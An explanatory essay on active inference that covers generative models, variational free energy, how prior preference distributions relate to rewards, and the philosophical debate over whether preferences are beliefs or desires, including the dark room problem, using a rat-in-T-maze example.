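# How preferences lead to actions in active inference agents

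## What active inference says about perception and action

Active inference is a framework for modelling how an agent, such as an animal or a robot, perceives its surroundings and acts on them. It grew out of theoretical neuroscience, chiefly the work of Karl Friston at University College London. The agent has a probabilistic model of how the world produces its sensations. It uses this model to work out what probably caused its sensations, which is perception, and to choose and follow a course of action that would probably bring about the sensations it prefers. *Active Inference on Discrete State-Spaces* (Da Costa, Parr and colleagues, 2020) lists simulations of reading, eye movements, navigation, impulsive choice and hallucinations, among many others.

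An active inference agent represents its goals as a probability distribution over what it might observe, with high probability on the observations it prefers. It needs no separate reward, whereas in reinforcement learning, the best-known alternative, the agent tries to collect a numerical reward. Everything in an active inference model is therefore a probability, but the model needs a good deal more machinery to turn preferences into actions.

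### The free energy principle and active inference

The free energy principle is a claim about anything that persists. In *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) ask what a thing must do, given that it exists, whereas biologists usually ask what it must do in order to exist. In short, it must keep to its characteristic states. Pezzulo, Parr and Friston (2024), in *Active inference as a theory of sentient behavior*, give the example of a fish, for which being out of water is "surprising", meaning improbable. A fish that often entered such states would not survive long.

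*Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (de Vries, 2026) makes three assumptions. First, the system and its surroundings change under fixed forces plus random noise. Second, the long-run probability of finding them in each possible state stays constant (this is the steady-state density). Third, a boundary called the "Markov blanket" separates inside from outside, so that anything passing between the two goes through sensory states and active states. Under these assumptions, the system tends to drift back toward the states it usually occupies, and this drift can also be described as lowering a statistical quantity called variational free energy. De Vries points out that the equations allow but do not require internal states to be read as beliefs about the outside world.

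The free energy principle is too general to predict much about any particular animal. Friston and colleagues compare it with the principle of least action in physics, which does not explain how to throw a ball. Experiments cannot refute the principle because it is mathematics, but they can refute the models of particular creatures that active inference is used to build.

The term "active inference" is used loosely, which causes confusion. Da Costa and colleagues apply it both to the principle and to a "process theory", a hypothesis about the computations by which brains carry out the principle. According to *Resilience and active inference*, people who do applied modelling usually use the term more narrowly, for inference in models where the world moves in steps between a limited number of states. Even then, the term does not refer to a single algorithm. *Active Inference and Human–Computer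 Interaction* (2024) describes a framework whose user must specify many components before running a model. The modellers' sense is the useful one for asking how preferences lead to actions, because it requires someone to write the preferences down.

### The parts of the model

A rat stands at the junction of a T-shaped maze. One arm holds cheese and the other gives a shock, but the rat cannot see which arm has the cheese. A cue behind it, at the foot of the T, shows where the cheese is. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, use a simplified version of this task in which the agent cannot leave the first arm it enters and keeps getting whatever it finds there. It is therefore sensible to check the cue before choosing an arm.

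*Active Inference* (Friston, FitzGerald and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes the generative process, which is the maze itself, from the generative model, which is the rat's model of the maze. The two can differ, and the rat acts on its beliefs about the maze even when they are wrong. A "belief" here is only a probability distribution and does not imply conscious thought.

The generative model is a joint probability distribution over hidden states, observations and policies. Hidden states are features of the world that the agent has to infer, such as which arm has the cheese and where in the maze the rat is standing. Observations are what the agent senses, such as the smell of cheese, a shock or the direction of the cue. Policies are possible sequences of actions, for instance "go to the cue, then turn right". In reinforcement learning, a policy is instead a rule that assigns an action to every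 state, a difference that Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019) warn readers about in *Active inference*. The two meanings coincide only when the agent plans a single step.

Modellers specify all this with a handful of arrays, known by letters.

- A is the likelihood, P(o|s): how probable each observation is in each hidden state. If the cheese is on the right, the cue probably points right. Heins, in *Tutorial 1*, a guide to the Python library pymdp, builds a grid of nine squares in which A is at first perfect, so that the agent always sees exactly where it is. He then blurs a corner square: an agent standing there has a one-in-three chance of seeing itself in that square or in either of two neighbouring ones.
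- B holds the transitions, P(next state | current state, action), with one table for each action. Turning right takes the rat into the right arm. No action moves the cheese.
- C is the prior preference distribution, P(o|C), high for cheese and low for shock.
- D is the agent's belief about the hidden state at the start. For a rat new to the maze, that is half and half on the location of the cheese.
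- E is habit: the probability of each policy before its consequences come into consideration. A rat that has turned left a hundred times may lean left whatever the cue shows.

*Beyond the Post Hoc User Study* (2026) presents A to D as the canonical set, and plenty of models leave E out, which amounts to treating all policies as equally habitual. Where E does appear, it joins a score for each policy called expected free energy, or G, which is lower for better policies. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) writes the combination as

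P(π) = σ(ln E − G)

where π is a policy and σ, the softmax function, turns a list of numbers into probabilities that sum to one. A strong habit raises a policy's probability and a bad score lowers it.

In the joint distribution that Friston and colleagues give in their 2017 paper, A, B and D each supply a factor, while C enters only through G, and so only through the probabilities of policies. De Vries instead multiplies a predictive model of the future by a separate preference term. In both formulations, one can change the agent's preferences without changing its predictions about what a given action will do.

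### Surprise, divergence and variational free energy

The surprise of an observation is the negative logarithm of its probability under the model, −ln P(o), and does not imply that the agent feels astonished. An observation with probability 1/2 has a surprise of about 0.69, and one with probability 1/100 has a surprise of about 4.6.

To find P(o) exactly, the agent would have to sum over every combination of hidden causes that might have produced the observation. That sum quickly becomes too large to compute. In an example from de Vries, a model has 80 unknown quantities, each with ten possible values, and the sum has 10⁸⁰ terms. The agent instead uses a manageable distribution over hidden states, Q(s), and adjusts it until it is as close as possible to the correct one.

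"Close" needs a measure, and the usual one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D_KL[Q ‖ P] = Σ Q(s) ln [Q(s) / P(s)]

This is the average difference, weighted by Q, between each state's log probability under Q and under P. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Swapping Q and P generally changes the result, so it is not a true distance.

Variational free energy, F, puts divergence and surprise together:

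F = D_KL[Q(s) ‖ P(s|o)] − ln P(o)

P(s|o) is the exact posterior, the belief that Bayes' rule would give after the observation. Since the divergence cannot be negative, F can never fall below the surprise. Adjusting Q to lower F therefore pulls the agent's beliefs toward the exact posterior, and when they meet, F equals the surprise. The formula still contains the two quantities that are too hard to compute, but it has an equivalent form that avoids them:

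F = D_KL[Q(s) ‖ P(s)] − E_Q[ln P(o|s)]

The first term, complexity, measures how far the new belief has moved from the prior belief P(s), which *Structure learning enhances concept formation in synthetic Active Inference agents* describes as how much one "changes one's mind". The second term, accuracy, is the average log probability of the actual observation over the states the agent now thinks likely. F is low when the new belief explains the observation well without moving further from the prior than the observation warrants.

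Small numbers make the trade-off visible. Suppose the rat starts at 0.5 for cheese on the right, and suppose the cue is unreliable and points the correct way only four times in five. The cue points right. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior for each state by the likelihood of the observation in that state, then divides by the total:

P(right | cue right) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8

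The same answer comes from trying out beliefs and looking for the lowest F.

| New belief that the cheese is on the right | Complexity | Accuracy | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (ignore the cue) | 0 | −0.916 | 0.916 |
| 0.8 (Bayes' rule) | 0.193 | −0.500 | 0.693 |
| 1.0 (trust the cue completely) | 0.693 | −0.223 | 0.916 |

Ignoring the cue adds no complexity but explains the observation badly, while jumping to certainty explains it best but requires the largest change in belief. These two errors happen to give the same F here. The belief of 0.8 gives a lower F of 0.693, which is exactly the surprise of seeing the cue point right, −ln 0.5.

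With an even prior, the posterior equals the reliability of the cue, which hides how much the prior can matter. A medical example from de Vries shows the prior's effect. A disease affects 1% of people, and a test detects it in 95% of those who have it but also comes back positive in 15% of those who don't. A patient who tests positive has only about a 6% chance of being ill, because healthy people far outnumber sick ones.

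The rat's update did not use the preference distribution C, so a rat that preferred shocks to cheese would also have reached 0.8. The code in Heins's tutorial has the same structure. The function that infers the hidden state takes the observation, A and the current prior as inputs, and C is first used in the function that scores actions.

### The continuous form and the discrete form

An agent can make its model and its sensations agree by changing its beliefs or by acting to change its sensations. Pezzulo and colleagues treat the second option as the step that links action to perception, and there are two quite different ways to model it.

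The older formulation of active inference uses continuous time and continuous quantities, such as the angle of a joint. On this account, the brain sends the muscles predictions of what the limb should be feeling, rather than commands. If the arm hangs straight but the brain predicts a bent arm, reflexes move the arm until the mismatch, called prediction error, is gone. Pezzulo and colleagues describe an extension of this idea to the body's internal regulation, where a set point such as normal body temperature serves as the prediction. Preferences lead directly to movement in this scheme, because the preferred value is the prediction and the movement cancels the error. In its basic form, the scheme does not compare alternative actions.

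The discrete form, with its arrays A to E, came later, for problems that consist of separate decisions, such as which arm to enter, where to look next, or which button to press in an experiment. Here the agent infers its own policy along with the other unknowns, treating several policies as rival hypotheses about what it will do. For each policy, it also represents a set of future states that may never come about. The two forms are compatible, and Da Costa and colleagues mention mixed models in which a discrete part makes the decision and a continuous part carries out the movement. But only the discrete form contains a choice between actions in the ordinary sense, and there the short route from preference to movement is no longer available. The rat's prediction that it will probably get cheese if it turns right and its preference for cheese are separate distributions, so a further step has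 to combine them.

### Two senses of preference maintenance

That step is easy to miss because "maintaining a preference" can mean two things. One is storing a preference distribution, as Heins's program does in its C array, which stays in memory while the program runs, whatever the agent does. The other is remaining in preferred states, as the fish does by staying in water. Da Costa and colleagues encourage this second sense when they identify a system's steady-state density with "the agent's preferences", so that a system's preferred states are simply the ones it usually occupies.

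Storing a preference is different from tending to stay in certain states, and a system can do either without the other. A rat stuck in the shock arm still has its stored preference for cheese, but it can't act on it. A system may also keep to its usual states for years without containing anything like a list of them.

Neither sense includes choosing. Sajid and colleagues define variational free energy and show that it accounts for perception, but then write that "the 'active' part of the formulation is still lacking". The rat at the junction has read the cue and is fairly sure that the cheese is on the right. It has a table of where each turn would take it and a stored preference for cheese, but nothing so far has made it turn. We still need to explain what must be added to a stored preference before a system selects an action.

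## The prior preference distribution

In the maze that Wilson and colleagues use, the rat can observe cheese, a shock, and the cue's two signals, "left" and "right". The prior preference distribution, P(o|C), assigns a probability to each of these four observations, and the probabilities sum to one. Cheese might have a probability of 0.9 and a shock 0.002. These probabilities represent how strongly the rat favours each observation, not how often it will occur.

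### From scores to probabilities

Modellers usually start with scores, which can be any numbers, and use the softmax function to turn them into probabilities:

P(o|C) = exp(c_o) / Σ exp(c_j)

Here c_o is the score of observation o, and the sum covers every possible observation j. Suppose a modeller scores cheese at +3, a shock at −3 and each of the cue's two signals at 0. The exponentials are 20.09, 0.05, 1 and 1, which add up to 22.14. Dividing each exponential by that total gives the probabilities.

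| Observation | Score | Probability | Log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | +3 | 0.907 | −0.097 |
| Shock | −3 | 0.002 | −6.097 |
| "Left" | 0 | 0.045 | −3.097 |
| "Right" | 0 | 0.045 | −3.097 |

Every log probability equals the score minus 3.097, which is the logarithm of 22.14. The agent uses these log probabilities when it compares policies.

The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. Adding ten to all four scores multiplies every exponential and their total by the same factor, so the probabilities don't change. A score of zero therefore has no special meaning, and the cue's signals are neutral here only because their score is halfway between those of cheese and shock. Cheese scores three more than either signal, which makes it e³, or about 20, times as probable, and it is about 400 times as probable as a shock. Adding a third neutral signal to the maze would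 lower the log probability of cheese from −0.097 to −0.141, but the rat would like cheese no less, because the differences between cheese's score and the others would be unchanged.

Multiplying the scores by a positive number changes the strength of the preferences but not their order. Doubling the scores raises the probability of cheese to 0.995, and halving them lowers it to 0.67.

Papers define C differently. In *Active inference with reusable state-dependent value profiles*, C is the list of scores before the softmax, while in *Sophisticated Inference* (2020) it is the log probabilities. Those two differ only by a constant, so mixing them up is harmless, but confusing scores with probabilities changes how much more probable one outcome is than another. *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time* (van Oostrum, Langer and Ay, 2024) gives an "unnormalized preference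 distribution" for its T-maze, with the values 3 for a reward, 2 for no reward and 1 for a loss. If these values are unnormalized probabilities, a reward is 1.5 times as probable as no reward, whereas if they are scores, it is e times as probable, or about 2.7. The policy probabilities reported in the paper fit the second reading.

An agent may also observe several kinds of things at once and have separate preferences about each. Wilson and colleagues describe the T-maze that comes with pymdp, in which the agent observes its position, its reward and the context, but has preferences only about the reward. Equal scores express indifference, so if all positions have the same score, the agent has no preference about where it stands.

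### Predictions and beliefs about the present

Preferences are easy to confuse with predictions, since papers often write both as P(o). Champion, Bowman and colleagues (2024), in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, call this a "dual meaning". A prediction is the probability the generative model gives an observation, averaged over all the hidden states that might produce it. A rat that has not seen the cue gives cheese a probability of one half if it turns right. After a reliable cue points right, the rat predicts cheese there with near certainty. Its preference for cheese stays at 0.907 throughout. Champion and colleagues note that preferences usually stay constant during a run, whereas predictions change with each new observation.

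In a later version of the paper, Champion and colleagues call the agent's predictions the "forecast" distribution and its preferences the "target" distribution. They cite an older paper by Parr and Friston that treats the two as the same. Van Oostrum and colleagues also distinguish the two, describing the preference distribution as "distinct from the generative model".

Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, accepts that many simulations specify preferences separately from the agent's predictive model, but writes that "this is not a deep feature of active inference". He points to a formulation in which that model, averaged over the actions the agent might take, also serves as the agent's preferences. To make the rat like shocks in that formulation, a modeller would have to change either its predictions or its expectations about its own actions. Separate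 distributions are easier to work with, but they leave open whether the agent believes it will get cheese or wants to get it, which is a question for the next section.

The prior over the present state, D, is also a short list of numbers, but it is distinct from the prior preferences, C. *Fleeing is believing*, which models behaviour under social threat, defines D over hidden states and C over observations. A rat with 0.9 on "cheese on the right" in D will tend to go right, whereas a rat with 0.9 on "cheese" in C will go wherever it thinks the cheese is. Observations soon override the 0.9 in D but don't change the 0.9 in C.

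### Rewards and utilities

Mazzaglia, Verbelen and colleagues (2022), in *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action*, write that preferences belong to the agent, which would pursue them in any environment. They contrast this with reinforcement learning, where the reward belongs to the environment, so each environment needs its own. *As One and Many* applies the same idea to a simulated gambling task with three options. It labels the results "outcome 1" and "outcome 2" instead of "win" and "loss", because only the agent's preferences make one better than the other.

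In practice, preference distributions differ less from reward functions than they seem to. Active inference programs that run in environments built for reinforcement learning often treat the environment's reward as one more observation and assign a high preference to high rewards. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025) argue in *Prior preferences in active inference agents* that specifying a preference distribution "effectively corresponds to the design of a reward function". Kiefer similarly writes that in simulations, built-in preferences work much like a hand-made reward function.

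A utility function, the equivalent in decision theory, also gives each outcome a number, and a rational agent picks the option with the highest expected utility. Adding a constant to every utility doesn't affect the agent's choice, and the same is true of C. Doubling every utility doesn't affect the choice either, but doubling the scores in C can, because an active inference agent also values information and measures it on the same logarithmic scale. The size of the scores therefore determines how much the agent values getting what it prefers relative to finding things out. For example, reading a perfectly reliable cue is worth ln 2, or about 0.69, to a rat that has no idea where the cheese is. Cheese outweighs that information if it scores 3 above a neutral signal, but not if it scores only 0.3 above.

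A further restriction applies only when the number of possible outcomes is infinite. The exponentials of the utilities must have a finite sum, or they cannot be scaled into probabilities that sum to one. If an agent gains one unit of utility for every coin it has, without limit, the exponentials grow forever and their sum is infinite, so no preference distribution corresponds to that utility function.

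### What the exponential link establishes

The usual bridge between rewards and preferences is

P(o|C) ∝ exp(β r(o))

where r(o) is the reward for an observation and β sets how strongly the agent responds to differences in reward. *A formal model of interpersonal inference* uses a softmax of this kind to turn objective returns into an agent's prior beliefs about its final state. *Realising Synthetic Active Inference Agents, Part I* (2023) does the same with the utility of a reward in a T-maze.

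Taking logarithms shows why the formula works:

ln P(o|C) = β r(o) − constant

The constant is the same for every observation, so expected reward and expected log preference rank policies identically. A modeller can therefore use any finite table of rewards in active inference.

But the formula can also be inverted to turn any preference distribution without zeros into a reward function, by taking the distribution's logarithm and dividing by β. The formula is therefore a translation between two notations. Since the same behaviour fits both descriptions, it cannot show whether an animal has preferences or rewards, and it does not determine the value of β.

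Under this formula, an active inference agent still does not necessarily maximise reward, because expected log preference is only one part of the score it gives its policies. When observations reveal the hidden state exactly and the model has nothing left to learn, the score reduces to the KL divergence from predicted to preferred observations, which is lowest when the two distributions match. With the scores above, a perfect match would mean cheese 91% of the time and a shock about once in 440 observations, whereas a reward maximiser would take cheese every time.

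The gap closes as β grows, because an agent with a finite number of hidden states can learn only so much, while β can scale up the differences between rewards without limit. Torresan and colleagues cite a 2023 proof by Da Costa and colleagues that minimising expected free energy maximises reward over a finite number of steps. The proof assumes preferences of this exponential form and an agent that plans recursively, working out what it would believe after each future observation. It therefore does not cover active inference in general.

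Mazzaglia and colleagues describe another way to connect rewards to prior preferences, based on treating reinforcement learning as inference. This approach adds a variable for whether a time step is "optimal" and sets the probability that it is to exp(r), where r is the reward, which must be zero or less. The agent then infers its actions by assuming that every step is optimal. This puts the reward in a likelihood, whereas active inference puts it in a prior over observations. Converting between the two requires assuming that the log-likelihood of optimality equals the log prior over observations.

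### Preferences over observations or over states

The preferences so far have been over observations, but a modeller can place them over hidden states instead, and *Sophisticated Inference* allows both. The choice affects what satisfies the agent. A rat that prefers the smell of cheese is satisfied by the smell alone. A rat that prefers being next to cheese has to infer that the cheese is there, and a mistaken inference would satisfy it as well as a correct one.

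To specify preferences over observations, a modeller needs only an example of what the agent should sense, such as a photograph from the place a robot should reach. But matching a camera image pixel by pixel is difficult, and Mazzaglia and colleagues report that active inference programs have rarely used preferences over observations for image data. Preferences over states avoid this problem, but the modeller must know what the states are. When a neural network has learned its own hidden states, they may not correspond to anything a person could name. One compromise is to specify preferred observations and let the model infer which states they imply.

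Specifying preferences over both states and observations can lead to contradictions. Champion and colleagues give an example with two states and two observations. The agent gets observation 1 with probability 0.6 in the first state and 0.4 in the second, and the modeller wants it to prefer observation 1 with probability 0.8. Solving for the matching preferences over states gives 2 for the first state and −1 for the second, which are not probabilities. There is no valid solution because even an agent that is always in the first state gets observation 1 only 60% of the time. Any preference for observation 1 between 0.4 and 0.6 would have worked.

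A distribution over states, by contrast, always implies one over observations. Champion and colleagues conclude that preferences over states are safer where a model needs both, but that preferences over observations are often more practical. The problem is limited, because an agent with preferences only over observations can hold the 0.8 preference without inconsistency, although it will never fully achieve it.

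### Sharp, soft and changing preferences

Torresan and colleagues distinguish hard goals, which put nearly all the probability on a single state, from soft goals, which spread it over two or more. In a grid of squares, for instance, a soft preference might fall gradually with distance from the target square. They compare hard goals to sparse rewards in reinforcement learning, which an agent receives only when it succeeds, and soft goals to dense rewards, which it also receives for getting close.

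An agent with a hard goal has no reason to prefer a near miss to a distant one. A soft goal ranks failures, but the ranking can be wrong. If a wall stands between a nearby square and the target, for example, a preference based on straight-line distance will favour the wrong place. A very hard goal also outweighs almost everything else. *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (2024) simulates a T-maze in which the reward's location is preferred to neutral places by 1,000 units of log probability, or odds of about 10⁴³⁴ to one, which no feasible amount of information could outweigh. If the preference distribution gives an outcome a probability of exactly zero, the logarithm is minus infinity, so the agent would reject any policy with even a one-in-a-million chance of that outcome.

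The preferences a modeller can specify also depend on how finely they divide up the outcomes. *Computational Phenotyping in Psychiatry* uses a T-maze with seven outcomes, in which the subject strongly prefers a reward and strongly dislikes ending up in an arm without one. Standing in the middle of the maze is a separate outcome from finding an empty arm, so the modeller can make failure worse than never trying. A single "no reward" outcome would not allow this.

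Preferences can also change over time. The simplest choice is to use one distribution for every future step, which *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* treats as a special case. Such an agent might prefer cheese at every future step, so it gains by reaching the cheese early and staying there. The modeller can instead supply a different distribution for each step, which Torresan and colleagues call goal shaping. For example, a robot might prefer the corridor at step one, the doorway at step two and the charging point at step three. This gives the agent much more guidance, but someone has to know a good route beforehand. Torresan and colleagues compared hard and soft goals, each with and without shaping, and found that the choice affected how often the agents succeeded and how much they learned about their surroundings.

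Even when preferences vary by time step, van Oostrum and colleagues note, modellers often assume that the preference for a whole sequence is a product of preferences for the separate steps. Log preferences then add up, as rewards do, but the agent cannot prefer patterns across steps. It can prefer cheese at step one and water at step two, but it cannot prefer whichever of the two it did not have last time, unless the modeller includes its recent meals in the observations or states. *Active inference with reusable state-dependent value profiles* relaxes the fixed distribution in another way, by letting preferences depend on the inferred state.

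### Where preferences come from

In most simulations, the designer writes the preferences by hand. Torresan and colleagues say this is necessary because active inference agents generally cannot learn what they should do, although they mention exceptions.

The preferences of living things are usually explained by survival. Mazzaglia and colleagues suggest that organisms prefer whatever keeps their internal conditions stable, such as a normal body temperature, and Kiefer likewise treats preferences as built-in set points. A related proposal identifies preferences with the states an organism usually occupies. Survival explains why a mammal should prefer a body temperature of 37 °C to 42 °C, but it is less helpful for choosing the exact score of each outcome. To model a hungry animal in the cold, a researcher must specify how many degrees of cooling the animal would accept in exchange for a meal,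 which a list of set points does not provide.

An agent can learn preferences by counting. It keeps a count for each observation, adds one whenever it makes that observation, and divides by the total to get probabilities. Statisticians call this updating a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over sets of probabilities. Van Oostrum and colleagues use a version of it to learn A, B and D, and a 2021 paper by Sajid and colleagues applies a Dirichlet prior to preferences.

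Suppose the rat starts with a count of one for each of its four observations, so it has no preference. It then finds cheese six times, gets two shocks and never looks at the cue. The counts are now 7, 3, 1 and 1, which gives probabilities of 0.58 for cheese, 0.25 for a shock and 0.08 for each signal. The rat has learned to like cheese, but it has also learned to prefer shocks to harmless signals, because it has had more shocks. With this basic form of counting, an agent learns to prefer what is familiar, which works for a fish that has always lived in water but would lead an animal raised in bad conditions to prefer them.

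Learning preferences from an expert avoids part of this problem, because an expert's experiences contain fewer shocks. *Prior Preference Learning from Experts* (2021), by Shin, Kim and Hwang, takes this approach. Mazzaglia and colleagues compare learning from demonstrations to inverse reinforcement learning, which works out a reward function from examples of good behaviour. But an expert's experiences still mix goals with the steps on the way to them. An expert rat visits the cue on every trial, so a learner that only counted visits would conclude that the cue was as desirable as the cheese.

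Torresan and colleagues write that researchers have "largely overlooked" how to specify preferences and what effect the specification has, even though many reviews cover the rest of the theory in detail. Three years earlier, Mazzaglia and colleagues had described the problem as unresolved for many practical applications. The neglect is hard to justify, because minimising free energy does not by itself give an agent any particular goal. With the same model of the maze and the same planning method, the rat goes to the cheese under one set of scores and to the shock under another.

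## Whether a preferred observation is believed or desired

Suppose someone stops putting cheese in the maze. After many empty trials, the rat gives cheese a probability of 0.05 whichever way it turns, but its preference distribution, C, still gives cheese 0.907. Both numbers are probabilities of the same observation, and active inference papers often call both distributions "prior beliefs". If the rat believed both, it would contradict itself, because cheese can't be 5% and 91% likely at once. But a hungry animal can expect no food and still want some without contradicting itself, so C may not be a belief even though it has the form of one.

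### Direction of fit

Philosophers separate beliefs from desires by their "direction of fit". A belief that doesn't match the world should change, whereas a desire that doesn't match gives the agent a reason to change the world. A rat that finds both arms of the maze empty should lower its prediction of cheese, but the discovery gives it no reason to want cheese less.

The Humean theory of motivation, named after the philosopher David Hume, rests on this difference. Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum (2024), in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, describe the theory as holding that purposeful action requires both a belief and a desire, that desires do not reduce to beliefs, and that only desires move anyone to act. Sun and Firestone (2020), in *The Dark Room Problem*, give the example of someone who drinks because they want to quench their thirst and believe that water will do it. Neither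 the desire nor the belief on its own would explain the drinking.

An opponent of the Humean theory can still accept both directions of fit. Perhaps there is only one kind of mental state, which sometimes changes to match the world and sometimes makes the agent change the world.

### Desires as predictions

Some supporters of predictive processing think that prediction is this single state. Predictive processing is a family of theories, closely related to active inference, in which the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and works to reduce its errors. The philosopher Andy Clark, the best-known defender of this view of desire, argues in *Beyond desire?* (2020) that desires "emerge as webs of prior 'beliefs'" that shape predictions. In an earlier paper, which Sun and Firestone quote, he treats the desire to drink a glass of water as a prediction that one is already drinking it. The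 prediction is false, so it produces errors, which the person removes by drinking. Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark write in *Controlled Optimism* (2020) that there is "no essential difference between goals or desires and beliefs or predictions".

But a thirsty person could also remove the error by correcting the prediction, which would be easier than finding water. Defenders of the view answer that this depends on precision, the degree of confidence that sets how much weight a prediction or piece of evidence carries. A very precise prediction is hard to revise, so the error remains until the person acts. Van de Cruys and colleagues therefore call direction of fit "a constant negotiation". They describe a child whose view of herself as a maths whiz works as a goal until she discovers that she isn't very good at maths and revises it. In *Born to act*, Krupnik (2025) also argues that the division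 between belief and desire is unnecessary. He defines desire as a series of inferences that starts with the agent's general emotional state and ends with the precision of particular policies.

Klein (2020), in *Predictive Processing*, objects that the theory has "no desires, no drives, no reward signals" with which to explain motivation. In another paper, which Junker and colleagues summarise, he argues that predictions cannot explain both action and learning what is worth doing. The prediction "I drink when I'm thirsty" can make someone drink only if it persists through long periods of thirst without water. But a person who learns that the water is contaminated should drop the prediction immediately. One could add exceptions for contaminated water, religious fasts and hunger strikes, but the list would never end. A person with separate desires can stop wanting tap water without changing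 their other beliefs.

Yon, Heyes and Press (2020), in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, find a similar problem within a single movement. One state cannot represent both that a hand is by someone's side and that the person would like it to be grasping a mug. Suppose the mug is 30 cm from the hand, and the brain estimates the hand's position by averaging its prediction (30 cm) with the sensory evidence (0 cm). Giving the prediction a weight of 0.9 creates a strong drive to move, but also puts the estimate at 27 cm before the hand has moved. Giving more weight to the evidence improves the estimate but weakens the drive. Predictive accounts of movement assume that the brain gives less weight to sensory evidence until the movement is complete, but people can watch their hand as they reach and correct it if something disturbs it. Yon and colleagues accept that some levels of the brain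 may not distinguish beliefs from desires, but doubt that this is true of every level.

They also cite addiction, in which people may expect no pleasure from a drug and still feel compelled to take it. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Clark could say that such people predict taking the drug, even if they don't predict enjoying it. Sun and Firestone present a harder case for him in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, a second letter from 2020. Someone going out for the evening predicts that they will drink too much, so they carry less cash and ask friends to watch them. If people acted to make their predictions true, this prediction should lead the person to drink more. One could add a second, more precise prediction of staying sober, but then the first prediction would function as a belief and the second as a desire.

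### The dark room

Animals explore and play, and most people would hate to spend days in a dark, quiet room where nothing happens. This is puzzling if living things act to avoid surprise, because an animal in such a room could soon predict everything it senses, so the room should suit it well.

*Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) presents the objection as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. Thornton, the information theorist, points out that surprise depends on the agent's model of the world. An agent with no model beyond the frequencies of its raw sensations would do best to block them out or go to the nearest dark room. But if the agent may have any model, whatever it does can count as avoiding surprise, and the free-energy principle becomes true by definition.

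Friston replies that the sensory signals in a dark room hardly vary, so they have low entropy, or average unpredictability, but they can still be surprising under the agent's own model. He argues that their average surprise under that model is what matters. For example, a cave animal might give darkness a probability of 0.99, and so a surprise of 0.01. An animal from a sunny habitat might give darkness 0.05, for a surprise of 3.0, and light 0.95, for a surprise of 0.05, so it would be less surprised outside. Evolution has produced species that live in caves, and Friston accepts that "Dark-Room agents can only exist if they can exist". He calls this tautology deliberate and compares it to natural selection, where organisms are here because they are fit and fit because they are here. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* (2013) makes the same argument and calls the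 problem "merely a misapprehension" about the meaning of surprise.

This reply works only if the animal doesn't get used to the dark. Suppose its 5% probability of darkness comes from 5 dark moments in the first 100 of its life. If it learned by counting, another 900 moments in the room would raise that probability to about 90%, and the surprise would fall from 3.0 to 0.1. Hunger wouldn't necessarily make it leave, because hunger is predictable too. Sun and Firestone quote Klein's forecast for himself in the room, "I will get more and more hungry, and then die". To leave, the animal needs a prior that experience in the room doesn't weaken. Such a prior has the direction of fit of a desire, because the animal changes its surroundings to match it instead of revising it.

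Van de Cruys and colleagues accept that some predictions must be stubborn, and call them "optimistic". For instance, a starving animal may keep expecting adequate blood sugar throughout a famine. Sun and Firestone answer that a prediction is optimistic only if the agent wants it to come true, so the word reintroduces desires. They also imagine a "Homeostatic Room" that meets the body's needs with a nutrient drip and a thermostat, but where most people still wouldn't stay. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* (2024) also rejects the label, since an agent suited to dark rooms would be just as "optimistic" when it sought one out. But it accepts Friston's original reply that surprise depends on the agent's model.

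Sun and Firestone mainly object that priors chosen in this way can fit any behaviour. If people leave dark rooms because they predict that they won't linger there, the same reasoning would explain dancing by a prediction that they won't stay still, and giving to charity by a prediction of good deeds. Sun and Firestone compare this to the behaviourist B. F. Skinner's attempt to explain all behaviour by reinforcement. When the linguist Noam Chomsky pointed out that people talk to themselves without reward, Skinner answered that they reinforce themselves. Chomsky replied that this explanation was either false or so flexible that it explained nothing. In the 2012 conversation, Clark himself worries that the free energy account may be "a little bit too accommodating".

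Van de Cruys and colleagues respond that ordinary explanations can be circular too, such as saying that people do charitable things because they want to act charitably. They add that their theory makes testable predictions once someone specifies an organism, its surroundings and its initial expectations. They are right that such a model can be tested, as long as the modeller does not pick new preferences after each trial. For example, a modeller who scores cheese at +3 and a shock at −3, and keeps those scores from one maze to the next, can be wrong about what the rat does. Utility functions must also stay fixed to be testable, because some utility function can explain almost any single choice afterwards. Sun and Firestone's objection therefore does not refute models with preferences, but it does undermine the ambition to derive everything an animal wants from avoiding surprise.

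Another reply is that leaving the room causes more surprise now but less later. In *Curious Inferences*, Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020) argue that an agent that plans over long sequences will explore, because information reduces its future errors. Sun and Firestone ask how far ahead such an agent should look. They also mention people who replay a favourite song they know by heart, and a terminally ill patient who takes a long-planned trip. Neither activity does much to improve future predictions. Curiosity might explain why someone leaves the room, but not why they go to the kitchen when they already know what is in the fridge.

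*Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)* (2024) considers an agent whose preferences equal whatever its world model already predicts with confidence. Under the usual rule for choosing actions, this agent stays where it expects the least surprise, which the paper identifies as the dark room problem. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* (2018) concludes that an agent with suitable preferences of its own avoids the problem. The dark room objection is therefore strongest against agents that prefer only what they already expect.

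### Beliefs and preferences in the formal models

Junker and colleagues think much of this dispute comes from confusing two theories. In the first, which they call optimistic predictive processing, stubborn predictions drive action, as in Clark's account of drinking water. The second is preference predictive processing, which they trace to a 2015 paper by Friston and others. In this theory, the agent scores policies by how close they would bring it to preferred outcomes and how much uncertainty they would reduce. The discrete model of the rat belongs to the second theory.

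Junker and colleagues argue that active inference contains something like desire, using the example of an agent that prefers to see red but only ever encounters blue. The agent learns to expect blue everywhere and updates A accordingly, but its preferences, C, stay the same. They conclude that C works as a desire because the agent uses it as the benchmark for choosing policies and does not revise it along with its beliefs about the world.

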